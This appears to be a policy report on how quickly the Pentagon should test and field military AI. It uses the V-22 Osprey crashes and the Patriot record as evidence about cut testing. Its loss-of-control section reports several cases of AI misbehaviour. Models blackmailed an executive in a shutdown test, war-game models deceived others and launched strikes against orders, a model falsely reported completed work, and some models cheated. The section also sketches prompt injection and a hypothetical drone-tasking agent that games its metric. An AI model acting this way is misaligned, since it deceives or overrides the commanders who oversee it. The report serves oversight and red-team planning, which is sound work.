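GAO took these practices from leading commercial companies and recommended them mainly as a way to deliver useful systems sooner. It has no data on whether they reduce military accidents, and it did not provide the cost and savings estimate the Pentagon requested. The Pentagon may also carry out the recommendations selectively, adopting the faster methods while weakening the independent check on them. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered a more adaptable approach to testing together with less test oversight.

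### Fast security approval, mandatory capability test

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, look to save time in security authorization, which they separate from capability testing. A capability test shows whether a system does what the vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. They would give frequently updated AI models provisional security approval by default and monitor them continuously afterward, because a model has often changed before reviewers finish examining it. The capability test would stay compulsory and independent of the security review.

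Faster authorization could save a lot of time. Kane and Chaudhry put a single authorization at 12 to 18 months, and they cite a 2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported one that took less than six months. Suppose authorization takes 12 months and a capability test then takes three. Cutting authorization to one month would shorten the total from 15 months to four without changing the test. This weakens the claim that testing is the obvious place to save time, at least for AI software.

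However, the two reviews overlap more than this plan implies. An attacker can change which targets a model recommends by hiding instructions in a document it reads, a technique called prompt injection. This is both a security flaw and a capability failure. Kane and Chaudhry include prompt injection in their capability test, but this only helps if the test comes before anyone relies on the model.

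Kane and Chaudhry would also have testers compare models with human analysts on classified data. In such a comparison by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, the Pentagon's Maven targeting software identified objects correctly 60% of the time and analysts 84%. Testers would repeat their attacks on each new version of a model and measure how carefully operators check its output at combat speed. Because the Pentagon now relies on vendors to assess their own products, Kane and Chaudhry want universities and federally funded research centers to do some of the testing. They admit that the methods for such tests barely exist and the Pentagon lacks the staff to run them.

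### Would a fast test become a formality?

A compulsory test can become a formality if testers have too little time. Kane and Chaudhry themselves warn that reviewers who cannot keep up with a machine stop acting as a check on it. They cite reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person an AI system had marked as a target. Israel's military disputes parts of that account. Reviewing a target is also different from testing a system, but test staff would face similar pressure.

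Testers could face a very large workload. Kane and Chaudhry count eight companies with permission to supply models for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. If each released a new model every four months, testers would receive 24 models a year. If each test took three months, they would have six running at any time, each for a particular military use. The Pentagon already has trouble filling jobs of this kind.

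Testers do not have to test everything, though. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by treating a personnel tool like a weapon, and lighter checks on office software would free people to test more dangerous systems. Units can also skip versions. If a targeting team adopted one new model a year, testers could spend three months on that model and ignore the others. The team's model would be 15 months old by the time it was replaced, which is older than Hegseth wants, though he never estimated what units would lose by using an older model.

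A test can also be meaningless when nobody is rushing. The Navy was not replacing Aegis every four months, yet crews could often guess what was coming in its tests. Newsweek later reported that the Navy could not risk a failed trial because Congress might stop paying for the program. The testers needed the power to choose realistic conditions and report a failure to people outside the program, which more time would not have given them.

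They also need a standard that officials cannot lower when a deadline approaches. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose that every military AI system meet a minimum in five areas before fielding: alignment, evidence of reliable performance, oversight, data quality and the readiness of its users. They designed the scheme for narrow systems such as target recognition, not for general-purpose frontier models. They accept that complete confidence is impossible and that the scheme would slow deployment, because a safety-critical system might need thousands of simulated sorties. Someone would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable for each use.

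Congress could check such a test by asking how often testers delay, restrict or reject a system. If testers approve every model within 30 days for several years, that would mean either that vendors have become very good or that the test no longer works.

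## The case that hurried fielding leads to loss of control

An independent test protects troops only if a system behaves in combat as it did in testing. People who worry about loss of control doubt that advanced AI agents will, and they expect a kind of failure that conventional weapons don't have. A missile with a faulty seeker simply misses its target, but an AI agent that has learned the wrong goal can otherwise work properly, and it may keep pursuing that goal even after its operators try to correct it.

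### How misalignment differs from a fault

*Off Target* (2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) working paper by Withers, Kim and Chiu, distinguishes misalignment from unreliability. An unreliable system isn't good enough at its job yet, so making it more capable usually helps, but making a misaligned system more capable can make things worse. For example, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will get better at finding them. Its errors are also more likely to add up, because they all serve the same wrong objective.

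Two laboratory examples show how a system can learn the wrong aim. In one, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In the other, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. Longer testing on the original courses would not have revealed the problem unless someone had also thought to move the coin.

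Neither system had a concept of deception, but frontier models have learned a great deal about strategy and deception from human writing, which may make them harder to test. CNAS worries that one could recognize its own misalignment and hide it. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company, where they could read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair. When they faced shutdown, the models regularly blackmailed him. CNAS accepts that the scenario was contrived and that deployed models have misbehaved less severely than models in experiments, but it argues that a failure in a contrived test still limits how much assurance a developer can offer about anything else.

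### What operators would lose

People often discuss loss of control without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some effort, which excludes events that happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

On their account, an organization needs four things to stay in control. It must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. It needs a working loop in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts. It needs enough capacity to cope with the situations it faces, which engineers call requisite variety. The goals of its parts must also fit well enough with its own. If any of these fails, the organization loses at least some control.

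Chin and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with a delivery driver who steals the truck and its cargo. The truck runs well and the driver fully controls it, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. A military headquarters with a misaligned planning agent could lose control in the same way, even if every component passed inspection.

On this account, control also depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level. A headquarters could lose control of one agent, switch it off and still win the battle. The definition is useful because it allows for partial or temporary loss of control, but it is very broad. A unit that gets lost on the way to its objective has lost some control in this sense. It is therefore much easier to show that AI causes loss of control under this definition than to show that operators can no longer predict, constrain or override an AI system.

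### The chain from hurry to loss of control

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make the causal argument in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers deserve more attention as a source of catastrophe. They argue that these conflicts could make misaligned AI systems more likely to be deployed, more likely to be given dangerous powers, and harder to detect and correct. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and give no numerical estimates, which they say would be falsely precise.

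The first step is pressure to deploy. A government at war is short of time and money, and making a system safe takes both. If leaders fear losing the war more than a misaligned system, they may connect a capable but poorly aligned agent to military command, logistics or intelligence. As evidence, Kempkey and colleagues cite writing on civil wars, which last longer than they used to, and the war in Ukraine, which has outlasted predictions. This shows that the pressure can last for years, but not that anyone has fielded a misaligned system because of it.

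They say two of their assumptions could be wrong. War might make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, since a failure could be disastrous. Alignment might also require little sacrifice of speed or performance, leaving little to gain by skimping on it.

They are also unsure whether small wars add anything to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI creates. That doubt matters less for fielding in general, because the danger comes from hurry, whatever causes it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races between developers among the pressures to deploy before adequate safety testing, and the race that Hegseth describes creates the same pressure. Chin and colleagues give an example from before AI, when NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about its seals. Investigators found that the drive for 24 flights a year had contributed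 to unsafe launches.

Another factor is an AI system's affordances, meaning the permissions and access that let it do things. More information helps a misaligned agent understand its situation, authority to issue commands lets it act on its aims, and freedom from human approval means that early signs of trouble may go unnoticed. Kempkey and colleagues think the link between conflict and riskier permissions is strongest in fragile states during long wars, where AI may fill jobs that officials and officers used to do. They offer no case of this happening and say that both steps, from conflict to a greater sense of threat and from threat to riskier permissions, need empirical work. They also concede that human approval and audits could keep an agent in check, and that AI might strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption.

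The United States isn't a fragile state, but a headquarters short of planners would face a smaller version of the same temptation, and even a sensible commander might give in. Chin and colleagues argue that strict rules keep a subordinate's goals in line but leave it less able to deal with surprises. A commander who loosens the rules for an agent may therefore improve the odds of winning while making the agent more likely to go wrong.

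They also give a civilian example of excessive permissions. By their account, an AI coding agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Someone had inadvertently given it the authority to make those changes. Amazon could see that its service was down, but a commander may not notice that a plan has become subtly worse.

The last step in the argument is that failures become hard to detect and correct. Kempkey and colleagues expect leaders who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage to build their forces around AI early, which would make it expensive to remove later. They also expect AI systems from different owners to interact in ways that cause failures nobody could find by inspecting a single system. Outsiders may then lack reliable information about what is happening in a war zone, be unable to tell whether AI caused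 it, or have no safe way to shut the system down.

They consider this link the weakest because it depends on what leaders come to believe about AI. Satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public information could also make war zones easier to observe. Shutting a system down is easier for a military using its own agent, because a commander has the authority to order it off, but the military would still lose the agent's help.

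Kempkey and colleagues add that the whole chain depends on the smaller powers and armed groups they study first obtaining AI capable enough to be dangerous. The Pentagon already buys frontier models, so its access is not in doubt.

### Why military use may raise the risk

CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use than elsewhere. War produces situations that developers did not train a model for, and an enemy tries to create more of them. If the model learned a wrong aim that happened to match the right one in training, these situations are more likely to expose the difference, as moving the coin did with the agent trained to collect it. This is CNAS's best-supported reason, because researchers have produced this kind of failure in the laboratory.

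Military work also conflicts with how companies usually train their models. Developers reward models for being helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence officer must withhold secrets, a planner may need to deceive the enemy, and both may contribute to the use of force. A model for military use would have to do these things when authorized and refuse otherwise. CNAS considers this harder than ordinary alignment and worries that a model that has learned to deceive an enemy might also deceive its own commander.

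CNAS also suggests that fiction could influence military models. There is some evidence that training on stories about misbehaving AI makes models more likely to misbehave, and stories about military AI turning on its operators are common. But CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether a military setting changes a model's behavior.

Simulations offer a little evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes two sets. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders, with choices ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some deceived others without instruction or launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.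 Better reasoning did not remove the problem. These results show that language models can disobey in a war game, but the models are now old, and the researchers gave them a nuclear option that no real headquarters would connect to a chatbot.

CNAS is most concerned about models with strong cyber skills and models that help build other models. Operators would lose most of their control over a model that copied itself to outside computers, and a model that helped train its successors could pass on its faults. Even so, CNAS does not ask the Pentagon to slow down. It calls the urgency of recent US policy appropriate and argues that the advantage will go to whoever can deploy reliable systems.

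### A hypothetical planning agent

In a hypothetical scenario, a headquarters uses an AI agent to assign reconnaissance drones to requests from units in the field. The vendor releases a new model every month, and the headquarters adopts each one after a week of tests on recorded exercises. At first an officer approves every assignment.

The fourth model has a hidden flaw. Its developers rewarded it in training for closing requests, and it learned to close them the easiest way, whether or not the units got the information they needed. The flaw made no difference in the recorded exercises because the requests were simple. The model closes more requests than any earlier one, so it passes with the best score yet.

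Then the fighting intensifies. The agent produces 400 assignments a day, and checking them at three minutes each would take an officer 20 hours. The commander lets the agent send orders straight to the drones' tasking system and keeps human approval only for strikes. The agent starts marking difficult requests as duplicates and sends drones over open ground, where flights are quick and safe, so no drone observes a rocket battery hidden in a town. Officers still approve every strike, but the information they rely on now depends partly on the agent's choices.

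Units complain after two weeks. The requests are logged as closed on time, so the staff suspect enemy jamming. They then tighten the rule on duplicates, and the agent begins splitting difficult requests into several easy ones. By the time an analyst suspects the model, the headquarters has replaced it with one that handles the same requests differently. The staff could return to manual planning, but the experienced planners have moved to other jobs, and bringing them back would take days.

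The agent in this scenario does not need to want power or understand that it is doing anything wrong. The staff can still switch it off, so the loss of control is mild. A more serious version would require a model that understood the staff's intentions, concealed its own, and had access to systems beyond drone tasking. False records are plausible. CNAS notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done when tested on conversations resembling real use.

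Replacing models monthly instead of yearly makes a headquarters more likely to field a flawed model, but each flawed model is in use for less time. Suppose every new model has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw that the tests miss. A headquarters that changes models once a year has a 2% chance of getting a flawed model that year, while a headquarters that changes every month has about a 22% chance of getting at least one. But a flawed model then stays for one month instead of twelve, so if nobody ever catches the flaw, the expected time under a flawed model is about seven days a year in both cases.

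The two headquarters differ once people can learn from experience. If staff need six weeks to trace a problem to the model, the headquarters that changes models yearly can then go back to the old one, which cuts its expected time under a bad model to about one day a year. The headquarters that changes models monthly still averages seven days, because it replaces each bad model before anyone traces the problem to it. Shorter tests would make this worse if they let more flaws through. Some harms, such as a strike on the wrong building, also outlast the model that caused them.

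In practice, successive models from one company are not independent draws. They share data and training methods, so a flaw might persist long enough for the staff to find it. Newer models are also not always better aligned. CNAS points out that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than earlier models but unusually prone to cheating. Both companies then released models that were more capable and cheated less.

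### Objections

The most obvious objection is that militaries want weapons that obey. A commander whose career depends on the result has good reason to reject an agent that ignores orders. Scharre (2026), CNAS's executive vice president, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and writes that American troops "deserve AI they can trust." He blames slow adoption on bureaucracy and military culture, and thinks assurance will need to catch up.

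This objection is strong against an agent that disobeys openly, but weaker against the planning agent in the scenario, which appeared to obey and did better on the tests than its predecessors. Wanting an obedient agent only helps if the buyer can check that it obeys. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, which could mean that commanders refuse to use agents they can't verify. If they refuse, the first step in the argument fails. It is uncertain whether they would, especially since Hegseth has told them that delay is the greater risk.

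Critics can also point out that most fielded military AI is narrow. Software that recognizes tanks in photographs can't make plans, acquire passwords or notice that someone is testing it. It can still learn the wrong aim, but the result is close to an ordinary fault. The argument about persistent misaligned agents therefore has little bearing on most systems now in service.

Some recent uses are broader, though. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting software, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. That is one target every 86 seconds, so the scenario does not exaggerate the workload. But Claude was producing a ranked list, and nothing in their account suggests that it could issue orders. Fujimoto and Benz note that contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks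 to drones automatically, and they expect frontier models to be built into such tools. Hegseth's Agent Network project also suggests a move in that direction.

Physical limits and the chain of command provide further protection. An agent can't load bombs onto an aircraft, and pilots can question an order that makes no sense. Organizations also restrict what AI systems can reach, for example by confining cyber tools to isolated networks. CNAS expects these restrictions to loosen as models improve, because a better planner is more useful with access to command systems. This seems plausible, but it is a forecast about decisions commanders haven't made yet.

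Poor communications weaken some of these limits and strengthen others. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) says the American military should assume that most future operations will take place with poor or no connectivity. An operator who has lost contact with an agent can't correct it. But a disconnected agent can't copy itself elsewhere or send orders across the force, so the damage it can do is probably limited to the equipment it already controls.

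The argument also lacks a good example. Neither Kempkey and colleagues nor CNAS documents a case in which a military lost control of a misaligned AI agent. The recent incidents that Kempkey and colleagues cite took place during tests outside the military, and the 2010 Fire Scout incident resulted from an ordinary software fault. Supporters can reply that capable agents are new, that militaries keep failures secret, and that investigators may blame a misaligned agent's mistakes on jamming or human error. These replies are reasonable, but they only explain why evidence might be missing. The argument also becomes very hard to disprove if investigators can attribute every failure to causes other than misalignment.

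A military can test its safeguards before a real case occurs. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team, a group playing the adversary, acts as a misaligned model and has the same access the real model would have. The team looks for ways to cause harm without being caught. In the hypothetical headquarters, the team could mark difficult drone requests as duplicates and record how many days passed before someone noticed.

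## Whether cut tests cause accidents: the V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey provides firmer evidence about testing than a hypothetical headquarters does. Auditors counted the flight tests that the program's managers dropped. In April 2000, an Osprey crashed in conditions close to those that some of the dropped tests would have covered, killing 19 Marines. It is less clear whether running those tests would have prevented the deaths.

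Bell and Boeing build the V-22, a tiltrotor that takes off and lands like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane. Its two large rotors sit at the wingtips on engine pods called nacelles, which swivel upward for vertical flight and forward for cruising. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace helicopters that dated from the 1960s.

### How a V-22 loses lift on one side

A rotor lifts an aircraft by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks fast with little forward speed, it drops into the air it has just pushed down, and air starts to circulate around the blades instead of passing down through them. The rotor then loses lift. This is called vortex ring state. A pilot who is sinking too fast may naturally add power, but that makes the loss of lift worse. To recover, the pilot has to gain forward speed and fly into undisturbed air.

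In an ordinary helicopter the usual result is a hard landing. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which Defense Secretary William Cohen set up in December 2000, cited six such accidents in the Navy and Marine Corps since 1988. Five were hard landings that caused some damage, and one destroyed the aircraft.

If one of a V-22's rotors enters vortex ring state before the other, only that side loses lift, so the aircraft rolls sharply toward it, drops its nose and dives. At several thousand feet, the roll may carry the aircraft out of the disturbed air and the pilots have time to recover, but at a few hundred feet they may not have time.

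### The tests that managers dropped

Developmental flight tests of the production design began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Managers rearranged the tests several times to get back on schedule and within budget. The original plan for testing the aircraft's flying qualities had 103 test conditions at various speeds, weights and rates of descent, including tests to investigate vortex ring state. Managers cut the list to 49, and test pilots flew 33 of those. They did not fly the other 16, which called for a heavy aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots.

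The program skipped 70 of the 103 test conditions. Managers also decided to wait until after operational testing to map the combinations of height and speed that pilots must avoid. They proposed using simulators more to reduce the need for flights, but Navy inspectors doubted that the contractor's simulation had enough data to model a landing without engine power. Operational testers found that the contractor's simulator did not reproduce the loss of control that can follow a fast descent.

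Before operational testing began, the program's managers asked for 21 waivers. Eleven covered serious deficiencies that earlier tests had found, such as poor exterior lighting for night formation flying. Nine covered requirements the aircraft could not yet meet, including flight in icing conditions and air combat maneuvers, and one covered its poor reliability. The waivers show that the program was in a hurry, but they do not help explain the April crash, because none of those GAO listed concerned fast descents.

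GAO thought the problem went well beyond the Osprey. A program that fails a test looks less attractive and may lose funding, so managers have a reason to postpone difficult tests and say little about the results. Problems are then found late, when they cost the most to fix. The panel agreed, and wrote that testing had become "largely a report card for possible program cutbacks or cancellations". Osprey managers had good reason to worry about cancellation, because an earlier defense secretary had tried to end the program in 1989 and it survived only because of Congress.

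GAO blamed cost and schedule for the dropped descent tests, and neither review shows that anyone dropped them for fear of the results. A manager who is running late will make the same cut without that fear. Project leaders whom Hegseth judges by how fast they deploy AI would feel pressure both to save time and to avoid bad results.

### The crash at Marana

On the evening of April 8, 2000, four Ospreys left Yuma, Arizona, to practice evacuating civilians as part of the operational tests. Two of them flew ahead to the airport at Marana, near Tucson. The second carried four crew members and 15 passengers. Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine Corps aviation, presented the investigators' findings that July (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000).

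The lead crew started down late after its co-pilot dropped something, perhaps a map, and the crew spent about 25 seconds trying to retrieve it. Both aircraft reached the final approach 2,000 feet too high, and the lead pilot descended steeply instead of going around for another attempt. A tailwind that nobody had forecast was also pushing them toward the landing spot. The investigators estimated it at 10 to 15 knots, but McCorkle found no more than 8 in the flight recorder's data.

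The second pilot struggled to stay in position. He fell behind, descended at more than 3,700 feet per minute, got too close, climbed briefly, and then descended again to keep up. McCorkle thought the easy recovery from the first rapid descent may have made him complacent. During that descent, the Osprey still had plenty of forward speed, so its rotors were in clean air.

The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of May 9 gives the recorder's figures for the last seconds. Six seconds before impact, the aircraft was 350 feet up and flying at 41 knots. Two seconds later it was at 280 feet and 37 knots, which works out to a descent of 2,100 feet per minute. The flight manual limited descent to 800 feet per minute below 40 knots. The pilot had banked right and added a little right rudder to line up behind the leader. The aircraft rolled over, and the pilot applied full left stick,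 but it hit the ground upside down.

Investigators found no mechanical or software failure. They concluded that the slow, steep descent had most likely caused vortex ring state, a stall of the rotor blades, or both, and that poor coordination by the lead crew had contributed. McCorkle preferred the term "human factors" to "pilot error". He barred the two lead pilots from commanding an aircraft for six months.

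The panel spread the responsibility more widely, judging that the whole V-22 community had been poorly prepared. Because of a wording error, the manual placed its descent warning under emergency procedures for "settling with power", which to Navy pilots means having too little engine power to stay up. They call vortex ring state "power settling". The Army uses the two terms the other way round, and the engineer who wrote the warning had trained as an Army pilot. A 1995 safety analysis had rated the hazard as potentially catastrophic but remote. It did not mention a roll and listed only "Training" as a remedy.

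### The crash in North Carolina

The second crash, on December 11, 2000, killed all four Marines on board during a routine night approach in North Carolina. It started with a mechanical failure inside a nacelle, where a bundle of electrical wires had rubbed through a titanium hydraulic line. Maintenance crews could not have seen the wear because the nacelle had no inspection panel in the right place.

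Most of the hydraulic system had a full backup, but the line broke in a short stretch that did not. The controls on the left rotor became slower than those on the right. In simulations, the aircraft had still been flyable in that state. The pilots followed the manual's instruction to reset the flight controls, and did so repeatedly. Each reset triggered a fault in the control software that changed the rotors' thrust. Because the two rotors responded at different speeds, the aircraft swung from side to side until the pilots lost control.

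According to the panel, neither failure would necessarily have caused a crash on its own. The software fault had gone unnoticed through more than four years of laboratory tests and flights. Boeing had never run the software with the hydraulics damaged in that way. In 1996 its engineers had checked a set of such failures by analysis alone.

The program had also missed an earlier clue. In February 2000, a similar line failed on another Osprey just after takeoff. The pilot immediately landed back on the runway and had no time to press reset, so the software fault went undetected. Mechanics replaced the line and returned the aircraft to service.

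The December crash is therefore poor evidence about the effect of cutting tests, because nothing suggests that managers removed the relevant test from a plan. But it shows the danger of relying on analysis when a test is possible. Boeing owned a rig that could run the hydraulics and software together, but it waited until after the crash to upgrade the rig and start testing the failures it had checked on paper.

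### What the missing tests would have changed

The Marine Corps thought further testing would have made little difference at Marana. The manual already limited the rate of descent, and the pilot was descending at about two and a half times that limit. McCorkle believed the limit had a generous margin, and that an expensive test program would probably have led to a looser one. He also denied that the tiltrotor design was to blame, since any helicopter can enter vortex ring state. He recalled a single-rotor CH-53 that had crashed just as violently in Korea and killed 17 Marines.

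He was largely right about the limit. Before the crash, test pilots had tried ten descents below 40 knots, seven of them faster than 800 feet per minute. The fastest were 1,700 feet per minute at 8 knots and 1,600 at 40 knots. In the months after the crash, they entered full vortex ring state seven times, always at 2,600 feet per minute or more, so a pilot who obeyed the manual would have been safe.

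People did not know what could happen beyond the limit. In its November 2000 report, which GAO quotes, DOT&E said that testers had known vortex ring state was possible but had not expected the roll that followed. It also warned that pilots might get no easily recognizable sign that they were close to vortex ring state, whereas helicopter pilots usually feel a strong vibration first. McCorkle said that some Osprey pilots had descended at 1,200 feet per minute without trouble. Pilots who expect a hard landing at worst will treat a limit more casually than those who know the aircraft can roll over.

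The Navy's own operational testers wrote that the manual had too little text to warn pilots of the danger of fast descents because developmental testing of those descents was incomplete. This is the best evidence that the test cuts mattered.

It is still uncertain whether testing all 103 conditions would have revealed the roll. GAO did not give the descent rates in the original plan. If the plan went no faster than the 1,700 feet per minute that pilots tried, even the full set would probably have missed it. The 16 conditions that managers kept but nobody flew called for a heavy aircraft, whereas the one that crashed was carrying 15 passengers, fewer than the 24 the Marine Corps wanted the V-22 to carry. DOT&E noted that other military rotorcraft had historically gone without any testing in this region of the flight envelope and relied on general restrictions.

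The decision to end the early descent tests looked reasonable at the time. The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages naval aircraft, stopped them after the operational test team assured it that the 800-foot limit was acceptable. Ding argues that hearing from operators earlier would prevent accidents, but in this case operators had agreed to the limit without knowing what would happen if they broke it.

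Better knowledge might not have saved the crew either. It was dark, and the pilot was probably watching the lead aircraft instead of his instruments. McCorkle thought that by 380 feet the pilot could have managed a very hard landing at best. Putting the warning in the right part of the manual would not have required another test flight.

The missing tests would have had more effect on where the roll was discovered. The early descent tests were flown above 10,000 feet, where test pilots have room to recover. At Marana, a crew discovered the roll at about 300 feet with 15 passengers on board, because the program had moved on to operational testing. The panel later recommended that only essential personnel fly until the aircraft was ready for deployment. If the Marine Corps had followed that rule in April, the same mistake would have killed four people instead of 19.

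The number of crashes alone does not show that the cuts did harm. By the end of operational testing, the V-22 had had three major accidents in 3,883 flight hours, a rate of 77 per 100,000 hours. At the same stage, the rate was 79 for the F-14 fighter, 61 for the F-18 and 50 for the F-16. New military aircraft of that period crashed often, and a rate based on three accidents is too imprecise to distinguish a well-tested program from a poorly tested one. However, the V-22's accidents killed more people than those of all the other aircraft in the comparison combined.

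Cutting the tests probably contributed to the Marana crash, because it left pilots and engineers unaware of how dangerous a fast descent could be. But nobody can show that flying the tests would have prevented the crash.

### What testers found after the grounding

The Marine Corps grounded its Ospreys after the December crash, and Cohen put off the decision on full production. The panel found no fundamental flaw in the tiltrotor concept. It advised the Pentagon to continue the program but cut production to a minimum while engineers fixed the aircraft.

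Test flights resumed in May 2002, with fast descents as the first priority. DOT&E's assessment for 2003, *V-22 Osprey*, reports that the conditions needed to enter vortex ring state closely matched what aerodynamic models had predicted. The published limit stayed the same, and the V-22 had a wider margin between that limit and vortex ring state than other rotorcraft. This supports McCorkle's view of the limit.

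The models had also put the boundary in roughly the right place, which gives some support to replacing some flights with simulation. But before the crash, the engineers had not predicted how violent the roll would be, and the flight simulator could not reproduce it. A model that accurately predicts when an aircraft will get into trouble can therefore still be wrong about what happens next.

The flights also corrected an early explanation of the crash, that the pilot's turn triggered the roll. DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey* for the following year reports that when test pilots maneuvered inside the danger zone, their control inputs delayed the roll and did not cause it. McCorkle and the panel had both suspected the turn after reviewing the wreckage and the recorder. Their explanation was plausible because the controls turn a hovering V-22 by tilting one rotor back and the other forward, which could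 push one of them into vortex ring state first.

The program then rewrote the manual's warnings, made the descent-rate display easier to read and used the simulator to teach pilots to avoid vortex ring state. Test pilots also found a reliable way to escape it. A program official named Taylor told Flight International that tilting the nacelles forward for two seconds is enough to accelerate the aircraft into clean air. This would help little at 300 feet, but ordinary helicopters don't have the option at all.

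The aircraft also gained a cockpit warning, which McCorkle had thought would be very hard to develop. It sounds when the descent rate, airspeed, weight and other measurements approach dangerous values, but it cannot sense vortex ring state itself. Such a warning might have helped the Marana pilot, who was probably looking outside the cockpit.

Engineers corrected the software fault behind the December crash and rerouted the hydraulic lines away from the wires. By November 2003, inspectors had found no rubbing in more than 930 flight hours. DOT&E still wanted to know whether unusual winds or maneuvers could shrink the safety margin for descents.

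The Marine Corps had planned to have its first operational Ospreys in the spring of 2001, but despite the hurry it did not get them until 2007, and it kept flying its old helicopters in the meantime. The missing descent tests account for only part of the delay, because the aircraft was also unreliable and hard to maintain. But the program had skipped tests to save time, and it then had to fly many of them while the fleet waited.

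### The record since 2007

The Osprey has continued to have fatal accidents, which have killed more than 60 service members since 2000, according to Sampson (2026) in *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*. The Marine Corps version has flown more than 683,300 hours since it entered service, and the Marine Corps received the last of its 359 aircraft in July 2026.

Four Osprey crashes killed 20 people within 21 months. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) lists crashes in Norway in March 2022, California in June 2022, Australia in August 2023 and Japan in November 2023. Defense One (2025) traces recent fatal crashes to a clutch that slips and then grips again with a sudden surge of power, and to failures of the gearbox that drives a rotor. These two mechanical problems do not explain every accident. Newsday reported that GAO attributed most Osprey accidents to failed parts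 and human error.

The descent tests that managers cut in the 1990s would not have found either mechanical problem. Engineers first saw the clutch problem in 2010, three years after the Osprey entered service. A gearbox failure caused the crash off Japan, according to The Air Current, and led the Pentagon to ground the whole fleet from December 2023 to March 2024. *Flawed metal & failed communication* (Head, 2024) describes a persistent manufacturing problem that also affects other military and civil aircraft. Tests of a prototype made from sound metal could not detect a bad batch produced 20 years later. *AFSOC releases CV-22B Accident Investigation Board report* (Air Force Special Operations Command, 2026) confirmed that a gearbox failed again in New Mexico in November 2024, without injuries.

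Whether the Osprey is unusually dangerous depends partly on the period. In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, the defense analyst Laird (2025) argues that its long-run accident record is near the middle for US military aircraft, and that poor funding, training and maintenance are raising accident rates across several fleets. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) summarizes a GAO finding that the rates of the most serious accidents in the Marine Corps and Air Force versions rose in 2023 and 2024 above their average for the previous eight years.

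The official reviews blame slow fixes to known hazards more than poor testing. In December 2025, NAVAIR reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under established controls and made 32 recommendations. But its reviewers wrote that risk had been growing "since initial fielding" because the program had not promptly fixed hazards it had identified. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), published the same day, found that the services had not settled who was responsible for ensuring that known risks were addressed. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026) presented GAO's call for more oversight to Congress in February.

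The program did something similar in 2000, when Navy inspectors let the aircraft enter operational testing with dozens of serious deficiencies still open, on condition that officials approved a plan to resolve them. More testing would not have helped with faults that officials already knew about. Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* reports that the Marine Corps expects its whole Osprey fleet to have improved gearboxes by January 2033, about nine years after the crash off Japan.

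## Whether early use exposes what tests miss: the Patriot missile in 1991 and 2003

If operators can find the faults that testers miss, a military could shorten its tests and rely on combat experience instead. The Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, offers two checks on that idea. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down a British jet over Kuwait and an American one over Iraq, killing three airmen. By 2003 the Army had operated Patriot for 19 years and used it in one earlier war, so its crews had had plenty of time to find its faults.

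### What the Army hurried

The Army did not design Patriot for the job it did in 1991. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), it was meant for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Batteries would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot first gained a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles through upgrades that began in 1988.

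After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army sent Patriot batteries to Saudi Arabia and then to Israel. It generally kept them in fixed positions to defend against Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound. Nobody had used Patriot against a Scud before. With each launch, the Army learned more about how Scuds flew, and its project office in Alabama changed the software six times during the conflict. Supporters of fast fielding recommend a similar approach today.

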